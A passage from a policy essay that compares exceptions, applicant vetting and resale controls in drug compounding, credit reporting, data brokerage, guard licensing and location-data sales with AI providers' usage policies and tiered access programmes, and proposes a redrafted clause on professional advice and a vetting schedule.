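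The right label depends on the prescription. If a prescriber has considered the patient and noted a real reason, the sale is a permitted use. If the note is thin but formally complete, the pharmacy is using a gap, at least until a court or regulator rejects the note. If there is no note and the pharmacy keeps making copies in quantity, it is in breach.

### The crackdown of 2026

The FDA first targeted the advertising, publishing more than 55 warning letters to online sellers of compounded GLP-1s in September 2025. Most sellers carried on, and Spencer Fane's lawyers say the letters felt like "compliance theater" at the time.

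In January 2026 Novo Nordisk launched an approved Wegovy tablet. Some compounders had been making semaglutide tablets while no approved version existed, and observers expected them to stop. But on 5 February Hims & Hers, a large telehealth company, advertised the launch of a compounded semaglutide pill. Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* gives its price as $49 a month.

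Regulators and Novo Nordisk responded within four days. On 6 February the FDA announced that it would restrict the supply of GLP-1 ingredients for mass-marketed compounded drugs, and named Hims & Hers. The top lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said he would refer the company to the Justice Department. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill, and on 9 February Novo Nordisk sued it for patent infringement over both its pills and its injections. A patent suit lets Novo act without waiting for the FDA to decide what counts as a significant difference.

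The FDA then sent more warning letters about marketing. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* reports 30 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports 25 in June. These letters mostly concerned what sellers claimed about the drugs, so a seller could correct its website and keep selling the same vials.

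On 1 April the FDA clarified the exception. Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* describes the agency's example, in which a semaglutide injection with added vitamin B12 is still essentially a copy if approved products deliver both ingredients by injection and the amount of each is within, say, 10 per cent of the approved strength. The agency also repeated its threshold of four prescriptions a month.

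Law firms disagreed on whether the FDA's statement was new. Foley & Lardner called it the first time the FDA had expressly stated its test, while the National Law Review article traced the policy to the 2018 guidance. The statement was not binding law, and it did not specify how much a prescriber has to write down to show a significant difference, which was what pharmacies most needed to know.

The FDA has also proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and a third GLP-1, liraglutide, off the 503B bulks list, after compounders nominated them for it. This would stop outsourcing facilities from using the list to regain the permission to compound that they lost when the shortages ended. It would not affect 503A pharmacies, which make most of the "personalised" versions.

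In September 2026 the FDA finally challenged the prescribers' notes, in a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy in Houston about two mixtures of tirzepatide with vitamin B3 and one of semaglutide with B12. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026) reports that inspectors had found some prescriptions with no significant difference recorded and others with the same justification repeated for patient after patient. The FDA called the claimed differences "pretextual". It also accused the company of making copies in "inordinate amounts" (CBS News, *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*).

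*美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of a law firm's analysis, reports that the FDA treated the pharmacy's huge output as evidence that the differences were a pretext. The FDA also objected to telehealth platforms that gave prescribers a menu of preset options, even where a contract required the prescriber to exercise independent judgement. Both points suggest that the agency has stopped taking each note at face value and started looking at the pattern across them.

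The letter is an accusation, and a court could still disagree with it. The FDA inspected the pharmacy in November 2025 and issued the letter, based on the pharmacy's records, about ten months later.

A month later the government widened 503A for other drugs. HHS announced that it would not act against pharmacies that compound any of six unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that many people inject as wellness treatments (Lupkin, 2026, *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*). HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) gives "significant interest" in the peptides and the lack of approved products as reasons. Public demand is an odd reason for an exception about the needs of individual patients. HHS can withdraw the policy if safety problems appear, but the GLP-1 case suggests that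 withdrawal gets harder once an industry has developed.

### What patients save and what they risk

*'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) summarises compounders' argument that they increase access, lower prices and serve patients who need an individual version of a drug. The price argument has some force. Kinkade paid $250 a month instead of the $399 charged on Eli Lilly's website, saving nearly $1,800 a year. Saremi, who wants the trade to stop, concedes that the approved drugs are expensive and insurance coverage is inconsistent.

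The price gap has narrowed. TrumpRx, a federal website that lists discounted drugs, opened on the day Hims & Hers launched its pill. In February it listed Wegovy tablets at $149 to $299 a month and Wegovy injections at $199 to $349, both down from $1,349, and Zepbound at $299 to $449, down from $1,087. FDLI's *FDA Is Right to Prohibit Mass Production of Unapproved GLP-1 Drugs*, an opinion article by a consultant to life sciences companies, puts manufacturers' prices at $149 to $249 and concludes that cost no longer justifies the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because Kinkade's drug still cost much less compounded, and the Hims & Hers pill, at $49 a month, was a third of the lowest price for an approved tablet.

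Some of the safety evidence is direct. The FDA (2026) told Boothwyn Pharmacy that it had distributed drugs that failed sterility tests, including a tirzepatide injection, and others whose strength differed from the label. Inspectors found insanitary conditions at Empower where staff made products meant to be sterile, though this does not prove that any vial was contaminated.

Evidence of harm to patients is weaker. The FDLI article cites an analysis of adverse event reports in which people on compounded versions were more likely to have been hospitalised, or to have suffered from prescribing errors or contamination, than people on approved ones. Such reports do not establish cause, and because they depend on who chooses to report, they cannot give the rate of harm among everyone who takes the drugs.

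Patients may also not know what they are choosing. Pitts cites a study of 79 websites that sold compounded GLP-1s. Fewer than half disclosed that the FDA had not approved the products, and more than a third stated or implied that it had. A lower price is a poor defence of a sale if the buyer thinks she is getting the approved drug for less.

Saving money would not count as a significant difference, even for a fully informed buyer, because the exception concerns a change to the drug and what that change does for the patient. If Congress wants pharmacies to sell cheap copies of expensive drugs, it could explicitly permit this, subject to manufacturing standards. Patients now get the lower price only if someone records a medical reason that may not exist.

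### How Congress closed an exception for mortgage leads

In credit reporting, a legislature did manage to narrow an exception. Besides its usual permitted purposes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has a "firm offer" exception that lets a lender buy a list of people who meet its criteria, as long as it offers each of them credit and honours the offer if they still qualify. This exception is why Americans get so many credit card offers in the post.

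The credit bureaus found a more valuable use for the firm-offer exception. When someone applies for a mortgage, the lender requests her credit file, so the bureau learns that she is looking to borrow. The bureaus sold this information, called a trigger lead, to competing lenders, often within a day. Some applicants then received dozens of calls from strangers. The sales were lawful under the exception as long as the callers made firm offers of credit. People could opt out of such lists, but few knew to do so before they applied.

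Defenders of trigger leads argued that the leads brought borrowers competing offers, which can save a lot of money on a mortgage. Mortgage lenders had conflicting interests, since any lender could buy leads but could also lose customers to rivals that bought them. Their main trade association campaigned for restrictions.

The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026, kept the firm offer requirement and added a second test. A bureau may now sell a mortgage trigger lead only if the applicant has agreed to the sale, or if the buyer made or services her current mortgage or is a bank or credit union where she has an account.

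Congress based the new test on consent and existing accounts, which leave records that someone other than the buyer of the lead can check. If it had instead required callers to have the borrower's interests at heart, every caller would have claimed to. The test reduces competition somewhat, because an applicant who would have welcomed a stranger's cheaper offer may never hear of it. It also covers only mortgages, so it doesn't protect someone who applies for a car loan.

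### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave some of the judgement until afterwards. "Four prescriptions in a calendar month" is a rule, and "inordinate amounts" is a standard.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how often the question will come up. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to gather the facts and decide where the line goes, but it saves every licensee from guessing what a standard means and every enforcer from arguing about it. A rule therefore takes less work overall when the same situation recurs thousands of times, as it does in pharmacies and even more so in AI services.

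McBarnet's research on creative compliance is a reason for caution about precise thresholds, because the lawyers and accountants she studied liked them best. If the FDA had made its 10 per cent example the whole test, compounders could have avoided it with vitamin B12 at 11 per cent above the approved strength. The broader words "easily substitutable" are meant to cover such products.

Compounding law uses both a number and a standard. The number lets a pharmacist who makes three copies a month know they are safe without asking a lawyer. Above the number, the standard makes it harder for a large company to design its business around the line. The combination is sensible, but it is hard on honest pharmacies in the middle. A pharmacy with forty patients who need an altered drug has to hope that its prescribers have written enough, because the FDA has not explained how much they must write.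 A standard can also be slow to enforce. In the Empower case, the letter came long after the inspection, and the company could keep selling in the meantime.

### How AI companies word their exceptions

AI usage policies began with long lists of prohibitions. In a 2024 study, Klyman coded the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6. All 30 banned illegal content, but only 8 restricted medical advice. The number of restrictions is a poor guide to how strict a policy is, because it records only whether the policy mentions a subject. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Developers of open-weight models listed slightly more restrictions on average than the others, and Klyman suggests this may be because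 a ban constrains them little when they cannot enforce it.

He also found the lack of an exception a problem. Citing other researchers, he noted that none of seven major developers gave comprehensive exemptions for research, so someone who tested a model for dangerous behaviour could lose her account for it.

Current policies contain more exceptions, and they rely on different tests. The third policy compared here is Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), unchanged since December 2024.

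| What the exception depends on | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Customers may infer emotions at work or school if necessary for medical or safety reasons | Users may look for security flaws if the system's owner has authorised it | Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for a substantial public benefit |
| Professional review | Tailored advice that requires a licence needs "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" high-risk recommendations and be able to change them | Automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights need "human supervision" in high-risk fields |
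| Prior approval | National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need approval; partners may get other exceptions case by case | Security and life science users may apply for adjusted safeguards; some governments may get tailored contracts | The policy describes no application process |

Google's exception is the broadest of the three. A novelist who wants a violent scene may well qualify, but she cannot find out beforehand, and anyone with worse motives can claim to be writing a novel. When Google added the exception, it said the update did not change how it enforced its policy. The wording mainly leaves Google free to overlook violations it does not mind. A deployer could hardly base a business on such an uncertain exception, which limits both abuse and its value to honest users.

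OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions are almost the reverse. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. A business cannot easily serve its ordinary customers under an exception that names one company and one use. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an older help page about government customers, listed similar factors, plus the degree of independent and democratic oversight of the agency. Prior approval takes time and staff on both sides, though, and a small deployer may not get anyone to consider its request.

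Professional review lies between these two and most resembles the prescriber's note. Anthropic defines it in more detail than the others. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic also lists uses that don't require review, including general information and help understanding advice a qualified person has already given.

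Businesses could try to stretch the second exclusion. For example, an online clinic might have a doctor approve one standard treatment plan, then let the model explain it to each patient and answer questions about their other medicines. Anthropic's policy does not allow the explanation to amount to a further high-risk recommendation, but the clinic will be the first to decide whether an answer does so.

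Anthropic has already closed a larger gap. In August 2025 it stated that its high-risk requirements applied to outputs that reached consumers but not to dealings between businesses. A firm that sold a recruitment tool to employers could have argued that it was exempt because its customers were all businesses, although job applicants bore the consequences. The current requirements, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, apply to anyone who uses the model to screen or reject candidates, whoever the customer is.

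Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions may be the best drafted in the three policies. An insurer may use the model to pay a claim without human review, but not to refuse one, and a partial payment does not count as favourable. The exception also applies to approving coverage for medical care that a clinician has ordered. Like the new test for trigger leads, it relies on facts that leave a record, so an auditor can check whether the insurer paid in full without having to establish its intent.

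### One clause, redrafted

OpenAI's clause on professional advice prohibits tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The clause is short and easy to understand, and it allows many sensible arrangements. But a company could also employ one doctor to approve 3,000 treatment recommendations a day from a preset menu, and it would say that her involvement was appropriate.

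A tighter version might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

A tool may give a person tailored advice that requires a licence only if:

1. A professional who holds that licence has approved the advice because it suits that person's circumstances. Approval given mainly to complete a sale does not count.
2. Before the person receives the advice, the deployer's system records who reviewed it, how long they had it open, what the model proposed, what the reviewer changed and why the reviewer approved it. The deployer keeps the record for two years and shows it to the provider on request.
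3. No professional approves more than 60 pieces of advice in a working day. The provider may raise this limit for a deployer that shows that its cases are simple.

The first condition is a purpose test, and its main drawback is uncertainty. An honest online clinic also earns money when a patient accepts its advice, and it cannot prove what its doctors were thinking. A small company without lawyers might drop the product, which would most hurt patients with no doctor nearby. Honest cases can also look suspicious. Most people with mild hay fever should get much the same advice, so a careful reviewer may write the same reason forty times. A provider should treat repetition as grounds for a closer look rather than proof of a breach.

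If the record takes a minute per case, a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day spends an hour on it. It also creates a store of medical or legal secrets that someone could steal. The written reason may be the least useful part of the record. FDA inspectors noticed that Empower's justifications were identical, but a deployer with a language model can generate 3,000 differently worded reasons at almost no cost. A log showing that a reviewer had each case open for four seconds and never changed a word is harder to explain away, provided that the deployer has not falsified it.

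The volume limit is the simplest condition to check, but also the bluntest. A limit of 60 cases in an eight-hour day allows eight minutes for each, so a deployer with 3,000 requests a day would need 50 professionals. If the cases are simple enough to review in two minutes, 13 professionals could do the work, and customers would be paying for 37 more than necessary. Klyman's study found a modest precedent at AI21 Labs, which barred customers from automatically posting its models' output where more than 100 people might see it. A limit per professional is harder to enforce, because a doctor could approve 60 cases for one deployer and another 60 for a company that uses a different provider's model.

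A provider that will accept only one of the three should probably choose the record, because nobody can check the other two without it.

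## Vetting applicants and keeping track of who they are

A rule that a licensed doctor must review a model's advice works only if the provider knows that the deployer is a real company and the doctor is really a doctor. Licensors vet applicants to find this out, but vetting tends to fail in one of three ways. The licensor skips it, accepts a credential that people can buy, forge or borrow, or checks only once, and American data brokers have done all three.

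### Mail drops and public fax machines

ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold Social Security numbers, birth dates and credit histories to more than 50,000 businesses. It advertised that every customer had to pass "a rigorous credentialing process". In 2005 it acknowledged that outsiders had got hold of the financial records of more than 163,000 people.

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ChoicePoint approved customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. Some used public fax machines to submit applications for several supposedly separate companies. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint did not tighten its procedures even after law enforcement sent it subpoenas about fraud going back to 2001.

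The customers were outsiders posing as licensees, but the FTC alleged that ChoicePoint itself had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which required it to have reasonable procedures for checking who its customers were and why they wanted the reports. ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting a violation. It paid a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and another $5 million to compensate consumers. It also had to verify applicants' identities, audit how they used the reports and visit some of their premises. Visits are slow, but one would have revealed that an applicant's address was only a mail drop.

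In April 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases, and did not notice for four months. The FTC found that an unknown person searched the database for 30 days while the tool was off, exposing data on 13,750 people. This time ChoicePoint paid $275,000.

### The detective who ran 160,000 searches a month

Court Ventures, a California company, collected public court records. In 2010 it agreed with US Info Search, a data broker in Ohio, that each company's customers could search the other's data. US Info Search held Social Security numbers and birth dates for about 200 million Americans.

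Hieu Minh Ngo, a young hacker in Vietnam, wanted that data for a website where he sold identities to criminals. US Info Search rejected his application, according to a company statement reproduced in *Pointing fingers, Thursday edition* (Dissent, 2014). The company said it approved only about a fifth of business applicants. But Court Ventures accepted him as a private investigator in October 2010, and its agreement with US Info Search gave him access to the same database.

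Accounts differ on where he claimed to work. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site that interviewed him, reports that he posed as an investigator based in the United States. Insurance Journal (2014) cites a court document according to which he claimed to work for SG Investigators, a Singaporean firm. PropertyCasualty360 (2016) adds that he submitted doctored records he had obtained from a private investigator. So Court Ventures had asked for proof, but it seems to have relied on papers he supplied himself.

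His invoices should have looked odd for a detective. The first, in December 2010, was for 60,000 searches. By March 2012 he was averaging 160,000 a month, or one every five or six seconds for eight hours a day, seven days a week. He paid 14 cents a search, mostly by wire transfer from new accounts at banks in China, Malaysia and Singapore, and charged his own customers about a dollar.

In that month Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, bought Court Ventures and inherited Ngo as a customer. He kept his access until November, when the Secret Service told Experian that he was probably an identity thief. According to the Vermont Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2022), a settlement between Experian and 40 attorneys general, his customers ran about 1.8 million searches before the sale and 1.2 million after it. That works out at roughly 106,000 a month under the old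 owner and 150,000 under Experian.

Experian (2014) stressed that Ngo had obtained his access before it bought Court Ventures, and it sued the former owners. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) reported that an Experian executive told a Senate committee the company had not been able to get all the information it needed to vet Court Ventures before the purchase. This explains why Experian missed Ngo in March, but not why it missed him for the next eight months, when it was sending the invoices and receiving the wire transfers.

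A judge sentenced Ngo to 13 years in prison, and he served a little over seven, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Criminals filed false tax returns totalling $65 million in the names of 13,673 people whose details he had sold, according to the Justice Department's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison*. Experian paid the states $1 million ten years after the Secret Service's call.

The settlement also contains a rule that other licensors could copy. When Experian buys a company, it must review how that company vets its customers and, within 180 days of the purchase, re-vet any customer who poses a material risk. That deadline is long, since Ngo's customers could have run almost another million searches in that time.

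Asking Ngo for his papers again would not necessarily have stopped him. After Experian shut him out, he got an account at another broker, TLO, in much the same way. But by 2012 Experian also had a history of his searches and payments, which nobody had when he first applied.

### A stranger's file for $15

Ngo used forgery to get his own account, but later sellers often used someone else's. In 2023 a reporter typed a name and a state into a bot on the messaging app Telegram and paid $15 in Bitcoin. 404 Media's *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America* reports that the bot returned every US address where the person had lived, as far back as a college dormitory, along with relatives' names, phone numbers and a driver's licence number. For $20 the bot sometimes supplied a Social Security number as well. The files appeared to draw on credit headers, which US law protects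 much less than the rest of a credit file. In some cases criminals had got access by stealing the identities of former law enforcement officers.

KrebsOnSecurity (2023) traced a similar bot to US Info Search, the broker that had turned Ngo away more than a decade before. The criminals were using the account of a client the company had vetted, and the seller claimed to have stolen the login with malicious software. A manager said several fraudsters a month also applied for accounts themselves, with forged licences that looked like exact replicas. When he refused them, they came back within a week with the same credentials. He had told the police and the people whose identities they were using, but found both reluctant to act.

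Anyone who works in law enforcement can use that credential to apply to these brokers, and the United States alone has about 18,000 police jurisdictions. A thief who takes over one officer's email account may have enough to apply, so the credential's security depends on every department, including the most careless.

Federal authorities later charged a Baltimore man, Chouby Charleron, with running one of these lookup services. 404 Media's *Feds Charge Alleged ‘TLO’ Underground Data Broker* reports that he allegedly sold the details of more than 5,000 people, which his co-conspirators allegedly used for credit card fraud.

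Sellers call such services "TLO" after the broker that Ngo had also fooled, which now belongs to the credit bureau TransUnion. Vice's earlier article *Someone Scraped Massive Bank of Personal Data Used by Private Investigators* reports that a researcher found thousands of TLO reports on a website that appeared to belong to a real estate firm. TransUnion told Vice that it vets all users rigorously, controls and monitors their access, and scans the web for signs of misuse. It said that it immediately cuts off customers who misuse the data and helps to prosecute them. It also said that fraudsters often pass off other data as TLO's, and 404 Media agrees that services sold under that name do not always use TLO data.

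These are sensible safeguards, but TransUnion gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how well they work. Strict vetting of applicants would also do little to stop someone using a stolen login, because the account's real owner has already passed. The broker has to check who is using the account each time, for example by requiring a physical security key, and to notice when someone starts using a debt collector's account to answer queries from a Telegram bot.

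### Guards who bought the certificate

The British licence for security guards depends on a course certificate that some people have bought. The Security Industry Authority (SIA) decides what the course covers but does not teach it or approve the teachers. About 650 training firms teach it, according to Sims, in *Security Industry Authority “turning the tide” on training malpractice*. Awarding bodies, which issue the qualifications, approve and inspect the firms. In England, the awarding bodies are supervised by Ofqual, the qualifications regulator. An SIA official who checks a certificate therefore relies on a training firm that the SIA did not choose and an awarding body that it does not regulate.

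Stein reports in *Security guards face losing licences after fraudulent training exposé* that the BBC sent a reporter undercover in 2023. The BBC approached 12 firms that sold the door supervisor course, and four offered to cut it from the required six days to between one and a half and three. One college said the reporter could pay an extra £310 to start on day five, so he would miss first aid and conflict management. It allegedly told him to forge timesheets for the full course. The BBC said staff at a second college told trainees which answers to circle in the final exam, and to vary them sometimes so that the papers would not be identical. The first college declined to comment, and the second said it did not offer guard courses.

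Twelve firms are too few to estimate a rate for all 650, but official figures probably understate the problem. Awarding bodies issued over 170,000 of these qualifications in the previous financial year, and the SIA learned of only 70 cases about training. Sham courses produce few complaints because the trainer gets paid and the trainee saves several days.

The training firms breached terms that were already clear, but the guards are harder to classify. In a separate criminal investigation, the SIA suspended more than 130 licences after an awarding body asked one firm's former trainees to verify their qualifications and some did not. The SIA said that some learners in such cases had believed the course was genuine, while others may have known it was not. In either case, clubs may have been using untrained door staff.

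The SIA had the wrong powers for this problem. It could take away a guard's licence, but only an awarding body could stop a college from teaching the course. The SIA also normally waited until a qualification had proved unsound before suspending the licence based on it. Most of the punishment it could impose therefore fell on guards, often after they had started work. A BBC investigation in 2015 had led to the loss of more than 100 licences, and eight years later the BBC found the same kind of fraud at other colleges. Fullwood, an SIA director, reports in *Concerns about training malpractice in the delivery of SIA licence-linked qualifications* that the awarding bodies then suspended both colleges. The SIA suspended one person's licence and opened a criminal investigation into one of the colleges.

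The SIA has since made more use of its existing powers. In *Turning the tide on training malpractice* (2025), the SIA announced Operation RESOLUTE, a programme of unannounced inspections based on intelligence. Sims reports that the SIA made 120 per cent more unannounced visits between April and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Ten centres lost their approval, and the SIA revoked 17 licences in a criminal case. By comparison, some 200 visits between 2022 and the BBC's programme had led to three firms closing. In one week inspectors visited 15 centres and found four below standard, though they had chosen the 15 deliberately. In December 2025 police arrested a man on suspicion of fraud in licence-linked training, according to the SIA's *Operation RESOLUTE* (2025).

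Awarding bodies still had to withdraw the approvals, so the results depended on their cooperation. In July 2026 Ofqual acted against an awarding body itself, stopping BIIAB from taking new learners for guarding and door supervision courses (SIA, 2026). BIIAB was one of the awarding bodies for a college in the BBC's programme, though Ofqual may have acted for other reasons.

Some people skip the course altogether. SIA's *Security guard convicted for using fake licence* describes a man who paid £300 for a clone of somebody else's licence, less than the course and licence fee would have cost him. SIA's *Security guard convicted of licence fraud* describes a licensed guard who let another man work under his name. The man with the clone was an impostor, while the licensed guard was in breach of his licence for letting an impostor in. Employers caught both with routine checks, which work because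 an employer can compare the person at the door with the licence. These checks cannot expose a genuine licence that rests on a sham course.

### What AI companies check

Most developers can still start using a leading company's model with just an email address and a payment card, as PIRG's researchers did for their imaginary toy company. Providers reserve their serious checks for the capabilities that worry them most.

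In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other version, which refuses fewer requests and is for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams and biologists apply through separate verification programmes. Mythos users give up some privacy in return for access, because Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

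OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity, Daybreak, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added further levels of verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now has two approved levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red covers more powerful models and some built for security work, and only organisations can apply. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval.

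OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation must switch on access for particular users or projects, and may use it only on systems it owns or has permission to test. It may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue face different checks. They must be adults, prove their identity, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key; a passkey stored on a phone does not count. The key protects well against the kind of theft that supplied the Telegram bots, because software that steals a password cannot copy the key. But it does not stop account holders from willingly lending the key along with the password, much as the guard lent his licence.

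OpenAI also keeps checking users after it has approved them. A user who turns off the extra security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose access and have to prove his identity again. These checks concern the security of the account, so they would not detect that a security consultant who still has his key has changed employers or started working for criminals.

The checks create problems for honest users. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after finding a technical fault in its own verification process, and asked them to apply again with no guarantee of success. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and the programme is not available in every region. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but a person who fails because of a mistake may never find out what it was.

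### Who vouches for a scientist

A provider with thousands of applicants cannot know most of them personally, so it may want somebody else to vouch for them. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose this for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They borrow the idea from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious payments.

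They argue that screening software can compare a new protein with known dangerous ones, but nobody can reliably predict whether a truly novel design is harmful. A filter that checks only the model's output will therefore miss some threats, so they conclude that the company hosting the tool should also ask who is using it.

In the first of their three tiers, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution, which confirms who she is and what she plans to do, and vouches for her to the host. The host decides which institutions to trust, perhaps by looking for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and asks for more as the tool gets more dangerous. An institution can also sponsor a visitor or an independent researcher, but it risks its standing by doing so. People and organisations on government sanctions lists are excluded.

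The second tier checks what the tool produces against the researcher's stated purpose. A scientist working on a flu vaccine has a reason to generate something that resembles a viral protein, but one who said he was studying mitochondria would have to explain it. The third tier looks for suspicious patterns over months, and a human reviews the case before anyone loses access. Hosts would also share a list of the users and institutions they had excluded, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor, as Ngo did when he went from Experian to TLO.

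Requiring an institution to vouch for an applicant is better than asking the applicant for documents. Ngo could doctor an investigator's records at home, but he would have found it harder to get a university's biosafety office to confirm that he worked there. The host must find the office's contact details itself, because an impostor will supply false ones.

The guard training scandal suggests how the scheme could fail. A large university has little reason to risk its access for one dubious visitor. But Feldman and colleagues would also allow non-profit institutes and corporate laboratories to vouch, and a small one could start selling sponsorships, as the colleges sold short courses. Unlike the SIA, the host could at least stop accepting the institution's word. To do this well, it would have to test some of the vouching itself, for instance by asking randomly chosen sponsored researchers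 for evidence of their work.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot control models that people download and run themselves, and that a state could set up a front institution. An insider with a real job could also misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They expect little inconvenience for researchers, because most already need institutional approval for laboratory work, but nobody has tested this. They also leave review times and appeals to each host, which is a serious omission in a scheme with a shared blacklist. OpenAI's faulty verification locked people out of one company's programme, but a similar mistake on a shared list could lock a biologist out of every major tool in her field.

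For the most dangerous models, they suggest that a federal agency might also vet individual researchers. The United States already does something similar for dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories register and control access day to day, while the Justice Department runs its own security assessment of each person. Adding federal vetting is slower and more expensive, but it prevents a dishonest institution from giving someone access by itself.

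### A vetting schedule

Vetting biologists no more strictly than other customers would be reckless, but applying the stricter checks to everyone would drive away most of a provider's small developers. The schedule below is one way to vary the checks by customer. Its numbers are judgements rather than findings, and a provider should adjust them once it sees whom the checks catch.

| Type of access | Check at entry | Check again | Likely burden on a small developer |
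|---|---|---|---|
| General model, low volume | Working email, payment card, a short statement of the product and its audience | When use passes a cap set at sign-up, or the product or audience changes | A few minutes |
| Products for children, health, credit or similar uses, and any high-volume account | Company and one responsible person, confirmed in a public register; a look at the product | On a change of owner or use, when volume reaches twice the forecast, and every year | About a day |
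| Reduced safeguards for cybersecurity or biology | Identity of every user, physical security keys, and confirmation from an employer or sponsor whom the provider has contacted independently | As above, plus when a user changes jobs, and every six months | Several days, and possibly the search for a sponsor |

A change of owner should suspend the highest level of access until the provider has checked the buyer. For the middle level, a 30-day grace period would let an honest company keep its product running during a sale. The provider should also look at the account's payments and past use, since those exposed Ngo.

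A change of use is harder to detect, because the provider mostly depends on the deployer to report it. A company that sells a homework helper for university students may put the same software in a children's toy a year later and not think to mention it. The provider can ask every year what the product does and who uses it, which takes the deployer a minute to answer. The deployer then can't claim that nobody asked, and a false answer is a clear breach.

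The volume trigger should be based on what a customer could plausibly need. Ngo's searches grew by an average of about 7 per cent a month between his first invoice and Experian's purchase, so an alarm that compared each month with the last might never have gone off. An alarm based on what one private investigator could plausibly need would have gone off at the first invoice. Providers should therefore ask applicants to forecast their usage and question any forecast that does not suit the business. They should also add up usage across accounts that share a payment card or an owner, because a banned user can spread the work over many false accounts and keep each one below the threshold.

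Vetting will burden small firms more than large ones. A large company has staff for paperwork, but at a two-person firm, a day of forms takes one of the two people off the product. A legitimate new firm can also look like a front because it has no trading history, and its founders may work from a bedroom and use a mail drop to keep their home address from customers. The FTC was right to call mail drops a red flag at ChoicePoint, but an applicant who uses one should have a chance to explain, for example on a video call, before any refusal.

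Low caps help here because they let a small developer build and test a product before anyone asks for company documents. Providers should also decide within a fixed time, give a reason where they safely can, and let a person reconsider a refusal. OpenAI's refusal to explain a failed check is defensible when the applicant wants help with hacking tools, but it would be much harder to justify for a firm that needed ordinary access to keep its only product running.

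## Controlling resale and onward transfer

A licensor can vet a company well and still lose control when the company resells the good. Suppose a phone company sells location data to a wholesaler on condition that nobody uses it to track people secretly, and the wholesaler resells the data to an app maker. The phone company can sue the wholesaler, but it usually has no contract with the app maker. Even if a flow-down clause requires the wholesaler to pass the condition on, someone still has to check whether the app maker obeys it, and the wholesaler may lose a customer by asking.

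A long resale chain can be safer than a short one if each company checks for itself, because more companies have a chance to notice misuse. If each accepts its customer's word that the use is permitted, a chain of five companies may rely on a single check, made by the company that gains most from skipping it. The big American mobile carriers sold their subscribers' locations through chains like this until 2019.

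### From the phone company to the sheriff

Mobile carriers have to track roughly where each phone is to connect its calls. They sold access to this information to businesses such as roadside assistance services, which need to find broken-down cars. With few exceptions, a carrier must get a customer's express consent before it discloses such data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, extended this requirement to their business partners in 2007. It reasoned that carriers lost control of data once they shared it, and that ending a contract with a careless partner would not undo the harm.

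According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against AT&T, the company sold two wholesalers, LocationSmart and Zumigo, access to its customers' location data. These "aggregators" resold the access to service companies, sometimes through another intermediary, and 88 organisations had access in total. AT&T approved a specific purpose, or "use case", for each service company in advance. The service companies had to get the phone owners' consent, and the aggregators had to make sure they did. AT&T said it checked every day that each request came with a consent record, but it did not ask the owners themselves.

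One of the service companies was Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to prisons. AT&T had approved its use of phone location data for a service that handled inmates' collect calls. Securus also used this access for a product AT&T had never approved, which let police and prison officers look up a phone's location without its owner's knowledge. This breached Securus's terms, but AT&T could not tell because the requests for both products came with identical consent records.

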